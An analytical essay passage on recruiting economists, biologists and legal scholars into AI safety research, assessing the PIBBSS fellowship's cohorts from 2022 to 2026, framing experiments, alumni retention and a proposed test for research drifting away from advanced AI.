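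An average-sized move lowered an applicant's chance of admission by 5.3 percent. That is only 0.8 percentage points on a baseline of 15 percent, about the same effect as a slightly lower undergraduate grade average. The effect after admission was more serious, as students who had made an average-sized move graduated at a rate 10.7 percent lower at any given time. They published about as much as other students, received about as many citations, and were no more likely to be among the most successful.

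So even beginners face a penalty, though apparently a small one, and Xiang and colleagues found nothing to suggest that those who get through do exceptionally well. This counts against the hope that outsiders will see what insiders missed. Azoulay and colleagues, however, found that outsiders who entered a field after a star's death drew on different earlier research, and that their contributions were disproportionately likely to be highly cited. But those outsiders chose when to enter and what to study, and a recruiter cannot count on getting the same kind of person.

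More encouragingly, applicants with a referee who had published in the target field seemed to avoid about three quarters of the admission penalty. This estimate is uncertain because it was statistically significant on both alternative measures of distance but not on the main one. If it is right, a newcomer to alignment may gain more from an established researcher who will vouch for them than from any description of the field. Any success PIBBSS has had could therefore be due as much to its mentors as to the framing.

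Training programmes in other fields move people towards the subject they teach, but the size of the effect is hard to judge. *Mapping the mHealth Nexus* reports that about 63.8 percent of 163 scholars moved closer to mobile health research in the three years after an interdisciplinary training institute. If their research had changed direction at random, perhaps half would have moved closer, and people who apply to such an institute are probably already moving towards the field.

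### Experiments on wording

All of this concerns what researchers lose by changing fields, not whether a different description of AI safety would make them more interested. The few tests of that question have used AI researchers or the general public.

In the best-known study, *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling* (2022), Gates and Burns showed introductions to AI safety to 28 machine-learning researchers, picked at random from researchers with papers at three leading conferences. The participants rated how much they liked and agreed with each introduction and how informative it was. They preferred technical pieces by other machine-learning researchers, above all a series of blog posts by Jacob Steinhardt. They tended to dislike essays by Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith that Gates and Burns thought were great. They often complained that the materials were philosophical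 or speculative and focused too much on existential risk.

Several readers pointed out that Steinhardt's posts barely mention alignment and make no explicit claim about existential risk, which weakens this apparent support for a framing that leaves out catastrophe. One reader guessed that a typical researcher would enjoy the posts and carry on as before. Another noted that an article that didn't mention AI risk could have won. One defence of the gentle approach was that people who begin thinking about nearby topics may be more open to the full argument some months later. Nobody had data on which happens.

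The ratings may also have reflected who wrote each piece. A reader suggested giving the same texts different authors' names, and Gates agreed that perceived expertise in the field seemed important. If so, economists might respond to an appeal from another economist whatever its framing.

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and randomly assigned each of them one of four short readings. Three were an excerpt on alignment by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, an older warning about several technologies, and a vivid account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, for comparison, was a magazine article about AI that did not discuss existential risk. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but Field found no statistically significant differences between the readings' effects.

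The experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect, as only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 for each text. It may matter more that 77 percent of Field's experts agreed, before reading anything, that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, though most of them were not working on those risks. For them, the obstacle can hardly be outright rejection of the warning, so a framing designed to overcome disbelief would address the wrong problem.

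Direct warnings can also change minds. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed people at a Harvard event where Soares argued that sufficiently advanced AI threatens human extinction and Kestin raised counterarguments. Respondents estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if nobody did much to stop AI companies. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the event, the median estimate rose from 50 to 70 percent. Nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates, and none lowered theirs. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered their estimates, and none raised theirs. The 25 people from universities did not differ significantly from the rest.

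This audience had chosen to hear about AI and extinction, and was already alarmed when it arrived. By comparison, the median answer to a similar question among AI researchers in 2023 was 5 percent. Still, the result makes it harder to claim that warnings generally put newcomers off. But Kestin and Soares measured belief, and changing a belief during an evening is much easier than changing a research programme.

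There appears to be no comparable test on economists, biologists or political scientists, though one would not be hard to run. An organiser could invite economists to the same fellowship, randomly assigning each person an invitation with the general framing, a plain warning or a specific research problem, then record who applied and what they were working on two years later. Until someone does this, the claim that the framing attracts people whom warnings do not attract rests on indirect evidence about switching costs and on fellows' and organisers' accounts of their own experience.

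### Economists who came by other routes

It has become harder to believe that economists needed a general alignment framing to draw them into AI safety. In September 2025 the National Bureau of Economic Research, which organises much of the profession's work in the United States, held a conference at Stanford on "transformative AI". In *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek say they asked participants to suspend disbelief, assume that AI at the level of the world's brightest minds already exists, and think through what it would mean for their own area.

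That removes the same obstacle as the general framing, since nobody has to believe a forecast or give up their methods, but it doesn't require any claim that AI alignment resembles the problems of firms or markets. It also attracted prominent people. The resulting volume has sixteen studies, including one in which Joseph Stiglitz and a co-author argue that AI could weaken the incentive to produce original information.

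Most of the participants kept to their usual subjects, much as Myers would predict. They wrote about growth, wages, market concentration, the organisation of firms and the tax system. Gillian Hadfield, of the NeurIPS tutorial, wrote with a co-author about economies populated by AI agents. One study estimated how much to invest in AI safety. These subjects are important, but few concern how to stop people from losing control of advanced AI. The organisers' agenda, *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025), is broader. It lists nine challenges, including safety risks and the distribution of decision-making power.

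The same preference appeared in July 2026, when more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed an open letter on AI. As ABC News reported in *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026), the letter said that AI might become radically more powerful within ten years. Economists who signed it had accepted most of what an AI safety researcher would want them to accept about capabilities, but the one risk the letter named was an economic one, large-scale job displacement.

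*How Can Economists Have an Impact on the Risks of Transformative AI?*, a 2026 guide, takes a more direct approach. It tells economists that the risks may be as bad as human extinction, and suggests that any researcher in the field ask which risk their work addresses, and how. This keeps the economist's methods but makes the purpose explicit from the start. It is too early to say how many people the guide will recruit, and its readers are probably interested in AI already.

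So economists do take up advanced AI without the general framing, but perhaps few of them would work on loss of control without it. The framing may help here because it directs economists to the relation between people and AI systems, whereas the conference directed them to the economy around those systems.

### After the alarm of September 2026

Warnings reached a far larger audience in September 2026. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused leading AI companies of gambling with humanity's future. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment there, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10 percent. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) said anxiety about AI was reaching new highs. Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* pointed out that other researchers had resigned with similar statements for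 years, so the main change was in how much attention the public paid.

At least one well-known economist, Kaushik Basu, responded to the substance of the extinction warnings. His newspaper column *Is an AI-pocalypse inevitable?* uses the prisoner's dilemma to explain why companies that act separately may fail to slow down even if all of them would be better off doing so. Basu didn't need to be told that alignment was an economic problem. But a column is a small commitment, and he addressed a question that economists already know how to handle.

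Other economic commentators acknowledged the warnings and then turned to their usual concerns. Clark Center Forum's *AI Risks* (2026) opened with the extinction debate and noted that cynics could see why AI companies might talk up their technology before selling shares to the public. Most of the column was about overvalued stocks and the danger that a concentrated investment boom poses to the economy. A column on financial markets would be expected to focus on these topics, so it is weak evidence about economists in general, but it shows how easily someone can acknowledge the warnings and keep working on the same subject as before.

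Any effect on research is probably not visible yet, since a scientist who changed direction in September would have little to publish by December. But the alarm has weakened one argument for the framing. In 2022, a recruiter who avoided mentioning catastrophe could hope to reach economists before they had formed an opinion. Most economists have now heard the warning and have some opinion of it, so a recruiter who still avoids the subject may seem evasive.

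Alarm about AI has not made it easier for scientists to change fields. An economist who now worries about extinction has the same skills, colleagues and publication record as before, and may have no idea where to start. The part of the framing that connects alignment to existing research questions is therefore still useful, perhaps more than before, because more people want to contribute. It may matter most for biologists and scholars of institutions, who have less obvious reasons than economists to study AI. Recruiters could keep that part and say plainly that the purpose is to prevent people from losing control of advanced AI. They would lose some scientists who like the connection to their field but don't care about the risk, though these are probably the scientists most likely to drift away from that purpose.

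## Who came: the record of the PIBBSS fellowship, 2022 to 2026

PIBBSS has recruited in roughly this way since 2022. Its organisers show scientists a connection to their own field and say openly that the work is about AI risk. They have attracted capable researchers, at least a few of whom would probably not be working on AI risk otherwise. But few fellows have been economists or scholars of institutions, and by 2024 hardly any projects concerned social systems.

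### How the fellowship works

In the call for its first fellowship, PIBBSS asked what people can learn from biological and social systems about designing beneficial AI. It invited researchers from fields including ecology, neuroscience, sociology, political economy and legal theory. In its 2024 call, PIBBSS described its approach as a bet that researchers can understand key aspects of alignment by looking for parallels between intelligent behaviour in natural and artificial systems.

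This is a milder claim than the full general alignment framing. A biologist can believe that ant colonies and neural networks follow some of the same principles without thinking that an ant colony has an alignment problem. PIBBSS has also been clear about its purpose, and for its latest cohort, PIBBSS (2026) asked for people in relevant fields who are motivated to make AI safe and beneficial. Someone who liked the parallel but did not care about AI risk had little reason to apply, so the fellowship is a poor test of how such people respond to the framing.

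Fellows spend about three months on a project that connects their field to AI safety, usually with an alignment researcher as mentor. Applicants do not need to have a project in mind, because the organisers help them develop one during the interviews. The first fellows received $3,000 a month and help with travel and accommodation, according to PIBBSS's retrospective on the 2022 cohort. They took a six-week reading course on AI risk before they started.

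The organisers then held a retreat outside Oxford, which introduced fellows to reinforcement learning, information theory, and the argument that AI systems with very different goals might all seek power. Fellows also discussed how to recognise where an analogy with AI fails, which was sensible because an analogy had drawn them to the fellowship.

### The first cohort

In 2022, 121 people applied. PIBBSS gave about 60 of them a work task, interviewed about 40, and ended up with 20 fellows and 14 mentors. About five fellows came from philosophy, four from physics and complex systems, four from neuroscience and cognitive science, and three from biology. There were also about two economists, a chemist and a computational social scientist. Only about three of the 20 were social scientists, even in a year when PIBBSS advertised for sociologists and legal theorists by name.

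The organisers thought they had attracted philosophers, physicists and brain scientists particularly well, and biologists and computational social scientists reasonably well. They did poorly with scholars of legal and political theory, institutional economics and analytical sociology, and called this a missed opportunity. Scholars in these fields should most easily recognise their own subject in a comparison between AI and institutions.

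Myers's research on funding calls suggests one explanation. Physicists and computational neuroscientists already use much of the mathematics of machine learning, so moving into AI safety was a smaller change for them than for a legal theorist. The organisers may also have known more physicists and philosophers, and word of the fellowship may have spread through those networks. The applicant numbers fit both explanations.

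Only six of the 20 fellows had negligible earlier exposure to AI risk. Ten knew about it but had not taken part in technical discussions, and four had taken part in them. PIBBSS may have done something valuable by getting the 14 who already knew about AI risk to spend three months working on it, but this is different from reaching scientists who would never otherwise have considered the subject.

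The organisers believed the fellowship had a significant counterfactual effect on 12 fellows. Their stated reason was that many of the 12 had little or no previous exposure to AI risk. This is reasonable evidence that the fellowship taught them something, but weaker evidence that it changed their careers. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than three months after the fellowship ended, and many researchers who had never thought about AI risk soon began to. Some of the 12 might have done so then even without the fellowship.

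The organisers were also judging their own programme while applying for money to run it again. They were fairly frank about its failures, which makes their positive judgements more credible. They wrote that it was largely too early to tell whether people from such varied fields would stay, which was the most important question, but that their earlier doubts had not been confirmed.

There appears to be no published comparison between fellows and the applicants PIBBSS turned down, but better evidence may be obtainable. PIBBSS interviewed roughly 20 people who did not become fellows, and a researcher could look up what they have worked on since. The effects of the NIH grants that Myers studied faded after four to five years, and the first PIBBSS fellows reached the four-year mark only in September 2026.

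### What the first fellows found hard

The organisers judged that at least six to ten of the 20 fellows made interesting progress on promising research. Readers could not easily check this because the retrospective linked to none of the projects. When one reader asked why, the organisers replied that much of the work was unpublished. Some fellows were still developing their ideas or had submitted papers to journals and conferences, and other projects had mainly informed the mentor's research.

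The organisers suspected that academic incentives were partly responsible. Fellows tended to aim for papers, which take much longer to appear than forum posts, and some had other commitments that limited their time. The organisers therefore planned to be more careful about accepting people with conflicting incentives. This is understandable, but a political scientist who still needs publications for promotion has those incentives and is also the kind of person the general framing is supposed to attract.

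About half of the first cohort's projects dealt with abstract questions about agents, complex systems and minds, and roughly half of these projects gained momentum. Fellows could use concepts they already had, since the questions resembled ones that people in their home disciplines already ask. The organisers described their influence as a gentle push towards the versions of those questions that matter for alignment, and acknowledged that any benefit to AI safety would be mostly indirect.

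Fellows who tried to apply their knowledge to machine learning as developers practise it had a harder time. Using evolutionary theory to explain something in deep learning, for example, requires a much more exact account of how the two processes correspond than anyone has. The organisers found that success on these projects correlated strongly with how well fellows already knew machine learning, and that their own teaching had not filled the gaps well enough. They decided to teach more machine learning and to give more weight to prior experience with it when choosing fellows for such projects.

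That was probably the right decision for the research. It also favours applicants who have already moved partway towards AI and so need less persuading that their field is relevant.

### More experience, fewer social systems

The 2023 fellowship had 18 fellows and 11 mentors. *Retrospective*, by Nora Ammann and Dušan Nešić (2024), reported that the fellows averaged about three more years of research experience than those of 2022. The typical fellow was now finishing a doctorate or working as a postdoctoral researcher. The fellows spent the second half of the programme together in Prague, wrote three progress reports, and presented their work at a public symposium that drew about 170 visitors.

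These changes seem to have fixed much of the problem with output. Ammann and Nešić listed a project for every fellow, and only one fellow had submitted no written work. They were pleasantly surprised by how many fellows remained committed to AI risk, and believed they had caused more career changes than the year before. Fellows had gone on to publish relevant research, teach university courses on AI safety and join AI safety organisations.

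Most projects concerned natural systems. Matthew Lutz, who had studied army ants, looked for unexpected abilities in groups of language models, and Sambita Modak applied ideas from evolutionary theory to the text these models produce. Aysja Johnson explored whether some concepts take an organism less energy to use than others, which might explain why different minds arrive at the same ones. Ninell Oldenburg, one of the exceptions, built a simulation in which artificial agents work out a community's rules by watching who follows them and who breaks them.

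Ammann and Nešić still believed that there were valuable lessons to learn from social systems, but wrote that they had had more success with people in neuroscience, dynamical systems, natural philosophy and evolutionary theory.

One fellow's experience suggests that expertise transfers only in part. The fellow came to think that some regularities in biological neural networks might also exist in artificial ones. But they also concluded that the methods of computational neuroscience do not carry over one-to-one, and that some may yield nothing useful. This result is modest, but it is probably more reliable than the general argument from parallels, because the fellow had tried applying the methods.

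In 2024 the programme moved to a shared AI safety office in London. PIBBSS listed 12 projects in its retrospective, including one by a journalist preparing to write about AI safety. It reported more senior fellows, more work ready to publish, and more engagement with current machine-learning systems. One mentor placed a fellow's paper at about the 70th percentile of research on the inner workings of neural networks. That is respectable for someone new to the field, but it is weak evidence that outsiders see what specialists have missed.

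None of the 12 projects was about law, markets or political institutions. The closest was by Aron Vallinder, who used ideas from research on human culture to study how cooperation evolves among language models. The organisers said they wanted a better balance of research directions in future.

Part of the explanation is that PIBBSS deliberately shifted toward more concrete lines of research from the second half of 2023. In a later request for funding, it said it wanted theoretical ideas that researchers could test on existing AI systems. It also began pairing senior theorists with experienced machine-learning engineers, which addresses the weakness it found in 2022. A mathematician with a theorem about neural networks can make good use of such an engineer, but a scholar of parliaments may find it harder, because it is less obvious what experiment on a language model would test what they know.

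### Was it worth the mentors' time?

Alignment mentors are scarce, so a programme that wasted their time could do harm even if its fellows enjoyed it. The mentors were mostly satisfied. Of the ten who answered a survey in 2022, eight said the fellowship was at least as good a use of their time as the alternative, including six who said it was better. In 2024, six of eight mentors rated the outcome of their project at 7 out of 10 or higher, and eight of nine said they were somewhat or pretty likely to want to mentor again.

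These people had volunteered to supervise scientists from other fields, so they were presumably sympathetic to the idea beforehand. Their answers are still some evidence, since they could see the work closely and could have spent their time on other things. Several said they had gained from their fellows' ideas, and one reported learning a theorem that the fellow had proved.

A few fellows in 2023 had no mentor, and Ammann and Nešić thought this had worked well. This is some evidence that supervision does not explain all of the programme's success, although the organisers let people work alone only when they were already confident in both the person and the project.

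### Growth since 2024

Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk, recommended $239,000 for the fellowship in March 2023. In April 2025 it recommended three more grants totalling $1,686,290, about seven times as much, according to Good Ventures' *PIBBSS — AI Safety Summer Fellowship (2025)* (2025). Open Philanthropy treats this funding as a way to build a community of people who work on global catastrophic risks, so it would presumably count a fellow who completes an ordinary project and then stays in the field as a success.

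Another funder, the Cooperative AI Foundation, supports a track within the fellowship for projects on the risks that arise when many AI systems interact, according to its *A Look At Our Recent Partnerships To Support Early-Career Researchers*. Fellows on that track are therefore responding to a defined topic as well as to a general parallel.

PIBBSS estimated that about $30,000 pays for one additional fellow for three months. This looks cheap beside Myers's figure of about $1 million a year for a small change of direction. The same $1 million would pay for about 33 extra fellows, and if only three of them changed direction permanently, each change would cost about $330,000.

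But the two figures measure different things. The $30,000 excludes most of the cost of running the organisation, and three months of work on a new subject is not a lasting change of direction. Fellows also chose to apply, and most are earlier in their careers than winners of large NIH grants. The comparison still suggests that a programme can attract people near the edge of a field for far less than it would cost to move a typical established scientist.

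The organisation is now called Principles of Intelligence, or PrincInt, though the fellowship keeps the old name. PIBBSS again addressed its 2025 call to doctoral and postdoctoral researchers, and said there that it had supported around 50 researchers so far. By early 2026 it had 73 alumni, which suggests the 2025 cohort had about 20 people. PrincInt then advertised a summer 2026 fellowship in London, paying $4,000 a month plus housing support, and named economics and political theory among the relevant fields.

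In the same announcement, PrincInt advertised two-year positions in Toronto for mathematicians to work on the foundations of understanding neural networks. These posts give people enough time to become productive in a new field, which a three-month fellowship cannot. The organisation has apparently not yet created equivalent posts for economists or legal scholars.

The latest cohort began in Cape Town in November 2026 and will run until February 2027. It has about 20 places and is the first in the Southern Hemisphere. Fellows receive $3,000 a month, accommodation, workday meals and a return flight. The call for applications again included political and economic theory, and the humanities more broadly.

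PIBBSS does not seem to have published retrospectives on the 2025 and summer 2026 cohorts like those for earlier years, so it is hard to tell whether the organisers corrected the imbalance they noticed in 2024. The calls show that they still want social scientists, but they also wanted them in 2022.

### A lawyer, an economist and three scientists

Gabriel Weil is the strongest individual case for recruiting from outside AI safety. He had trained in environmental law and worked on climate policy, including at the White House Council on Environmental Quality, before becoming a law professor. As a fellow in 2023, he wrote a paper on how tort law, the law of compensation for harm, could reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe.

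Weil continued this work in a February 2026 talk, which Harvard Law School announced as *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026). He set out a framework under which AI companies would be strictly liable, meaning that they would pay for the harm they cause even if they had been careful. They would also have to carry insurance, in amounts that rise with the potentially dangerous capabilities of their models. Punitive damages, which go beyond compensation for the actual loss, would address risks too large to insure.

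Gabriel Weil is now an associate professor at Touro University and a senior fellow at the Institute for Law & AI, and he regularly advises legislators and other policymakers, according to the institute's *Prof Gabriel Weil*. He also sits on the PIBBSS board, so he has an interest in its reputation, but his record before and after 2023 makes it plausible that the fellowship changed what he works on.

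It is less clear that the general framing did. Weil's proposal treats an AI company as a firm that imposes risks on other people, much as a polluter does. A climate lawyer can see its relevance without believing that AI systems, organisms and governments share one underlying problem. Weil needed an introduction to AI risk and time to write.

Cecilia Wood's 2023 project was closer to the general framing. She studied agents that can modify their own goals, which standard rational choice theory does not cover. Fixed goals are one of the assumptions that economists have to give up when the agent is an AI system. Wood is now a doctoral candidate in economics who applies economic theory to AI security, according to LSE's *Cecilia Wood*.

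However, Wood had already worked on AI safety at a fellowship in Mexico City before starting the doctorate. She had degrees in mathematics and philosophy and in economics, and had been an investment consultant. PIBBSS therefore helped someone already interested in AI safety build an economics career around AI. That may be easier than persuading an economics professor to switch from another subject, but it is a different kind of recruitment.

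Matthew Clarke came from biomedical research in 2024. He studied sparse autoencoders, which break a neural network's activity into features that people may be able to interpret. He found that these features do not occur independently, and that some appear together far more often than others. Anyone who interprets each feature separately could therefore miss part of what the network is doing.

The organisers praised the rigour Clarke brought from biomedicine and said his move had high counterfactual value. Their assessment was partly a prediction about his career, because they wrote it within months of the fellowship, when he was still preparing the results for publication. His project relied more on scientific habits useful in almost any field than on a special correspondence between organisms and AI.

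Jan Kirchner came from neuroscience and is now a researcher at Anthropic. In a quote on PrincInt's home page, Kirchner credits the programme with providing the environment needed for the change. By 2023 Kirchner was mentoring another fellow, Nischal Mainali, who used methods from neuroscience to study language models. If fellows often go on to mentor others, counting only the people PIBBSS recruits directly will understate its effect.

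Yevgeny Liokumovich, an assistant professor of mathematics at the University of Toronto, could have a similar influence. During the 2024 fellowship he worked on singular learning theory, which uses geometry to explain how statistical models generalise from their data. He hoped to supervise graduate students on related problems. PIBBSS thought he might not have moved into this research without the fellowship, though a mathematician working on such problems has little need for a framing about markets and organisms.

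### How many alumni stay?

Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* reports that about 80 percent of the alumni of nine fellowships were working in AI safety. This figure is widely cited, but it provides very little evidence about PIBBSS, because only 31 of the 647 people in the dataset came from that fellowship.

Because only 31 of the people counted were from PIBBSS, almost any retention rate there would be consistent with the overall rate of 80 percent. The other eight programmes would need to have kept 84 percent of their people if all 31 had left the field, and 79 percent if all 31 had stayed. Most of the other programmes also recruit from different groups, including people who already intend to work in AI safety or policy.

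The 80 percent figure is rough, as Clay acknowledged. Clay used AI tools to extract the data, then quickly judged who counted as working in AI safety, and told a reader there was no formal definition. The dataset includes people who were still on a fellowship. It also covers only those who mentioned their fellowship on LinkedIn, and people who returned to their original field may be less likely to list three months in AI safety. Clay left open how many people would have entered the field anyway.

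Five of the 31 PIBBSS alumni in the dataset had done another AI safety fellowship beforehand, and three did one afterwards. Most therefore seem to have come from outside the usual sequence of programmes, although people do not always list their less prestigious fellowships.

PrincInt's own total of 73 alumni in government, AI safety labs and universities should be read with similar care. Many fellows came from universities, so a later university job is not evidence that they changed subject. Daniel Herrmann, for example, was a fellow in 2022 and is now an assistant professor of philosophy. He reports that the fellowship still influences his work, which is more informative than his job title.

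### What attracted them

Fellows received a stipend, a mentor, a reading course, a group of colleagues and often housing, along with the suggestion that their field had something to teach AI researchers. Nobody has measured their effects separately. A neuroscientist who joined might also have done so if the same support had come with a plain warning about AI, or a list of ten problems for neuroscientists, instead of that suggestion.

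The alumni quoted on PrincInt's home page mostly mention people and support. Weil mentions time, encouragement and a broad range of perspectives, and Kirchner mentions the multidisciplinary environment and an introduction to the community. Agustín Martinez Suñé, who moved from a doctorate in computer science to AI safety research at Oxford, says the fellowship helped him discover how his expertise could contribute. Herrmann says something similar about academic philosophy. These last two comments come closest to describing the benefit claimed for the general framing, but a good mentor could have shown them the same thing.

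PrincInt chose these comments to attract applicants and donors, so they are not a fair sample. In its funding request, PIBBSS quoted a more detailed account from Fernando Rosas, an expert on complex systems who joined its longer programme for established researchers. Rosas had already looked into AI, but was put off because the field seemed to consist of engineers building ever larger models and vague discussions of policy. He did not know how to begin the kind of work he wanted to do. That changed at a PIBBSS retreat in 2024, where he met skilled people trying to understand rigorously how deep learning works and how to make it safe.

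Rosas's account supports part of the argument for the framing. He had the relevant expertise and some interest, but could not see a place for himself in the field until he met people who approached AI as scientists. A different description of the field might have helped him sooner, though no description may have been enough to convince him before he met those people.

PIBBSS is now well placed to test different invitations by assigning them at random, because it ran two application rounds for 2026 and recruits from many departments. Even a small trial might show whether political theorists and institutional economists, whom PIBBSS has struggled to attract since its first call, respond better to its usual appeal or to invitations that present specific problems in their disciplines.

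## When research drifts away from advanced AI, and why

Scientists can hold jobs in AI safety for years while their research drifts away from advanced AI. An economist who joins to study how developers might control AI agents could end up working on a theory of sales commissions, and a biologist could return to studying ants. Counting the alumni who still have jobs in the field will not reveal this drift.

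### A test for drift

One test for drift is whether anyone who builds, oversees or governs advanced AI would act differently if a project succeeded completely. The test assumes success so that a project isn't judged irrelevant just because it is difficult. For example, an attempt to prove that a training method always produces honest systems will probably fail, but it is clearly relevant.

As it stands, the test is too easy to pass. If a physicist showed developers how to train a model with half the computing power, they would act very differently, but AI could well become more dangerous. So the change must also make very large harm from advanced AI less likely. It helps to specify who would act differently and what they would decide. People who test models for deception can say whether "a company that runs such tests would add this measurement" is true, unlike "this will improve our understanding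 of agency," which doesn't specify a person or a decision.

Basic research needs some leeway. A mathematician who works on foundations may be unable to name any decision that the work will change in the next ten years. The work has not drifted if the mathematician can describe the steps between the result and a decision, and say which step is most likely to fail. But with enough steps, a researcher can connect almost anything to AI, so it is reasonable to require a first step that someone can check fairly soon. If that step fails and the researcher carries on exactly as before, the connection to AI probably never mattered much to the work.

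Recruits may also change subject because they have changed their minds. After a year in the field, a political scientist might conclude that governments will do more harm by misusing AI than by losing control of it. Other people can argue with that conclusion, whereas someone who drifted by letting each paper follow from the last never reached a conclusion to argue with.

Relabelling differs from drift because the work does not change. A chemist who renames a ten-year-old project to win a grant was never working on the funder's problem. The funder loses as much money as it would to drift, but it could have prevented the loss by examining the proposal more closely, whereas drift begins after the grant.

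### Liability for a disaster nobody can sue over

Gabriel Weil's work on tort law passes the test more clearly than almost anything else to come out of PIBBSS. Companies usually take more care when they expect to pay for the harm they cause. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil argues that this incentive will be too weak for AI, because most of the expected harm comes from catastrophes for which compensation would not be feasible. Nobody can sue after human extinction, and even a much smaller disaster could cost more than the company is worth. Weil therefore proposes punitive damages that make companies pay for catastrophic risk when they cause a smaller accident.

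As a hypothetical example, suppose an AI system has one chance in 100,000 of causing a catastrophe that would cost $10 trillion. The expected harm is $100 million, and the company expects to pay almost none of it. Suppose the same weakness also has one chance in 100 of causing a $50 million accident. The company's expected ordinary liability for that accident is $500,000, which gives it little reason to delay a release. If a court would add $10 billion in punitive damages for the accident, the company would expect to pay another $100 million, which equals the expected harm from the catastrophe.

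If the proposal worked, AI companies would spend more on safety before releasing a system. Legislators and judges would also have specific legal rules to change. Weil says in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary for AI safety readers, that current American law requires proof of negligence and greatly limits punitive damages.

A serious weakness of the proposal is that a company can reduce its expected punitive damages without reducing the catastrophic risk. In the same example, if the company makes the smaller accident ten times rarer and does nothing about the catastrophe, its expected punitive damages fall from $100 million to $10 million. In a reply to a reader, Weil agreed that liability could give companies strong incentives to eliminate warning shots without doing much about catastrophe. He would therefore allow punitive damages only to the extent that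 the most cost-effective ways of further reducing ordinary harm also tend to reduce the catastrophic risk. Courts would have to judge which safety measures do both, and AI researchers often disagree about that. The threat of punitive damages would also be a weak deterrent if no smaller accident is likely to precede the catastrophe.

Other legal scholars see a smaller role for tort law. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argued that it should mostly fill gaps until governments introduce meaningful regulation. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replied that liability directly addresses the core policy problem. They disagree about how much the work matters, but both sides assume it is relevant to advanced AI.

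Weil's own work has moved closer to advanced AI. In the interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (Filan, 2024), recorded some months after the fellowship, the host still introduced him as working primarily on climate change law and policy. By February 2026, a speaker biography published by Harvard College (2026) described his research as focused on liability for catastrophic AI risk. The legislators he advises can also tell him when an idea is of no use to them, and few scientists have access to that kind of feedback.

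### Cases that are harder to judge

A study of drug companies could pass the test without mentioning AI. For example, an economist might find that managers report alarming trial results sooner when the staff who ran the trials can go directly to the regulator. A legislator deciding how AI companies must report dangerous test results could use this finding if the two industries are similar enough in the relevant respect. Searching titles for "AI" to measure drift would miss this study and count as relevant many papers on AI and wages that fail the test. Whether other economists would have done the study anyway affects what a funder's money achieves, but not whether the study is relevant.

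In contract theory, a single assumption can determine whether a result is relevant to advanced AI. Carroll's guarantee fails if the agent has an option that does severe harm nobody measures. Suppose an economist strengthens the guarantee but still excludes such options. A firm could use the result to pay its salespeople, but a developer worried about losing control of an AI agent would do nothing differently. A second economist who allows for even a small chance of a catastrophic option might tell the developer when not to use the agent at all. The two papers could have nearly the same title, references and mathematics. A referee in economics would have no special reason to prefer the second, and may well prefer the first if its theorem is neater.

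Theorists often solve a simple case before a hard one, so an economist may reasonably exclude catastrophe at first. One paper that excludes it is little evidence of drift. If the economist still excludes catastrophe three papers later, and no longer mentions this as a limitation, the work has probably drifted.

Aysja Johnson's 2023 fellowship project on abstraction in living things is harder to assess. The first part of the project argues that organisms favour concepts that take little energy to use. If neural networks favour similarly efficient concepts, people who inspect a network have more reason to expect concepts they would recognise, and could rely on inspection a little more. The argument may not apply to networks, because a network in training doesn't have to find food to fuel its thinking as an animal does. But researchers could check whether networks also favour concepts that take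 less computation, and early steps like this make basic research credible.

Ammann and Nešić describe the second part as an attempt to clarify questions about agency and life, on the premise that science can explain what life is. An answer would be a great achievement in biology, but it is hard to name a developer or regulator who would decide differently because of it, and how it would lead to safer AI would need much more explanation. Johnson did not drift, though, since this was the project from the start. If it was too far from advanced AI, the people who chose it are responsible.

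Sometimes the recruit openly rejects the usual priorities. In February 2026, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* included a statement by Alistair Letcher, an Oxford doctoral student with a background in pure mathematics, who considers alignment between AI and humanity "less pressing than alignment between owners of AI and the rest of us". The general alignment framing makes this step easy, because the owners of AI and the public are also parties with different goals. Someone could then move on to studying inequality and never return to AI.

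But Letcher's statement is a claim about which danger from AI is greater, and people who disagree might answer that owners who cannot control their systems will not keep their power for long. Research on how to restrain the owners of advanced AI could change what governments do, so it passes the test too. Letcher's current work is also closer to the usual concerns than the statement suggests. Letcher is trying to make AI agents more robust and interpretable by extracting their implicit beliefs about the world, a method that people who oversee AI systems could use whichever danger is greater. It is therefore better to apply the test to someone's research than to their opinions.

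### Relevant work that leaves the biology behind

Recruits can also move towards mainstream AI safety research and away from the expertise they were recruited for. Matthew Clarke, the biomedical researcher in the 2024 cohort, is the best example. He found that some features of a neural network tend to appear together, which according to PIBBSS challenges basic assumptions about the method researchers use to extract them. His project passes the test because people who rely on such features to oversee a model would have a reason to examine groups of them as well as single ones.

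AI safety gained a good researcher, which might be all a funder cares about. The case is more awkward for the general alignment framing, because the result doesn't depend on how cells or bodies work. If rigour is what carries over, recruiters could look for careful scientists in any field, including chemists and astronomers whose subjects have no obvious parallel with AI, without claiming that organisms have an alignment problem. A biologist who turns to standard work on neural networks also competes with people who have studied machine learning for years. The parallel with biology might still be worth using if it persuades people like Clarke to apply, but organisers should then treat it as advertising and judge it by who applies.

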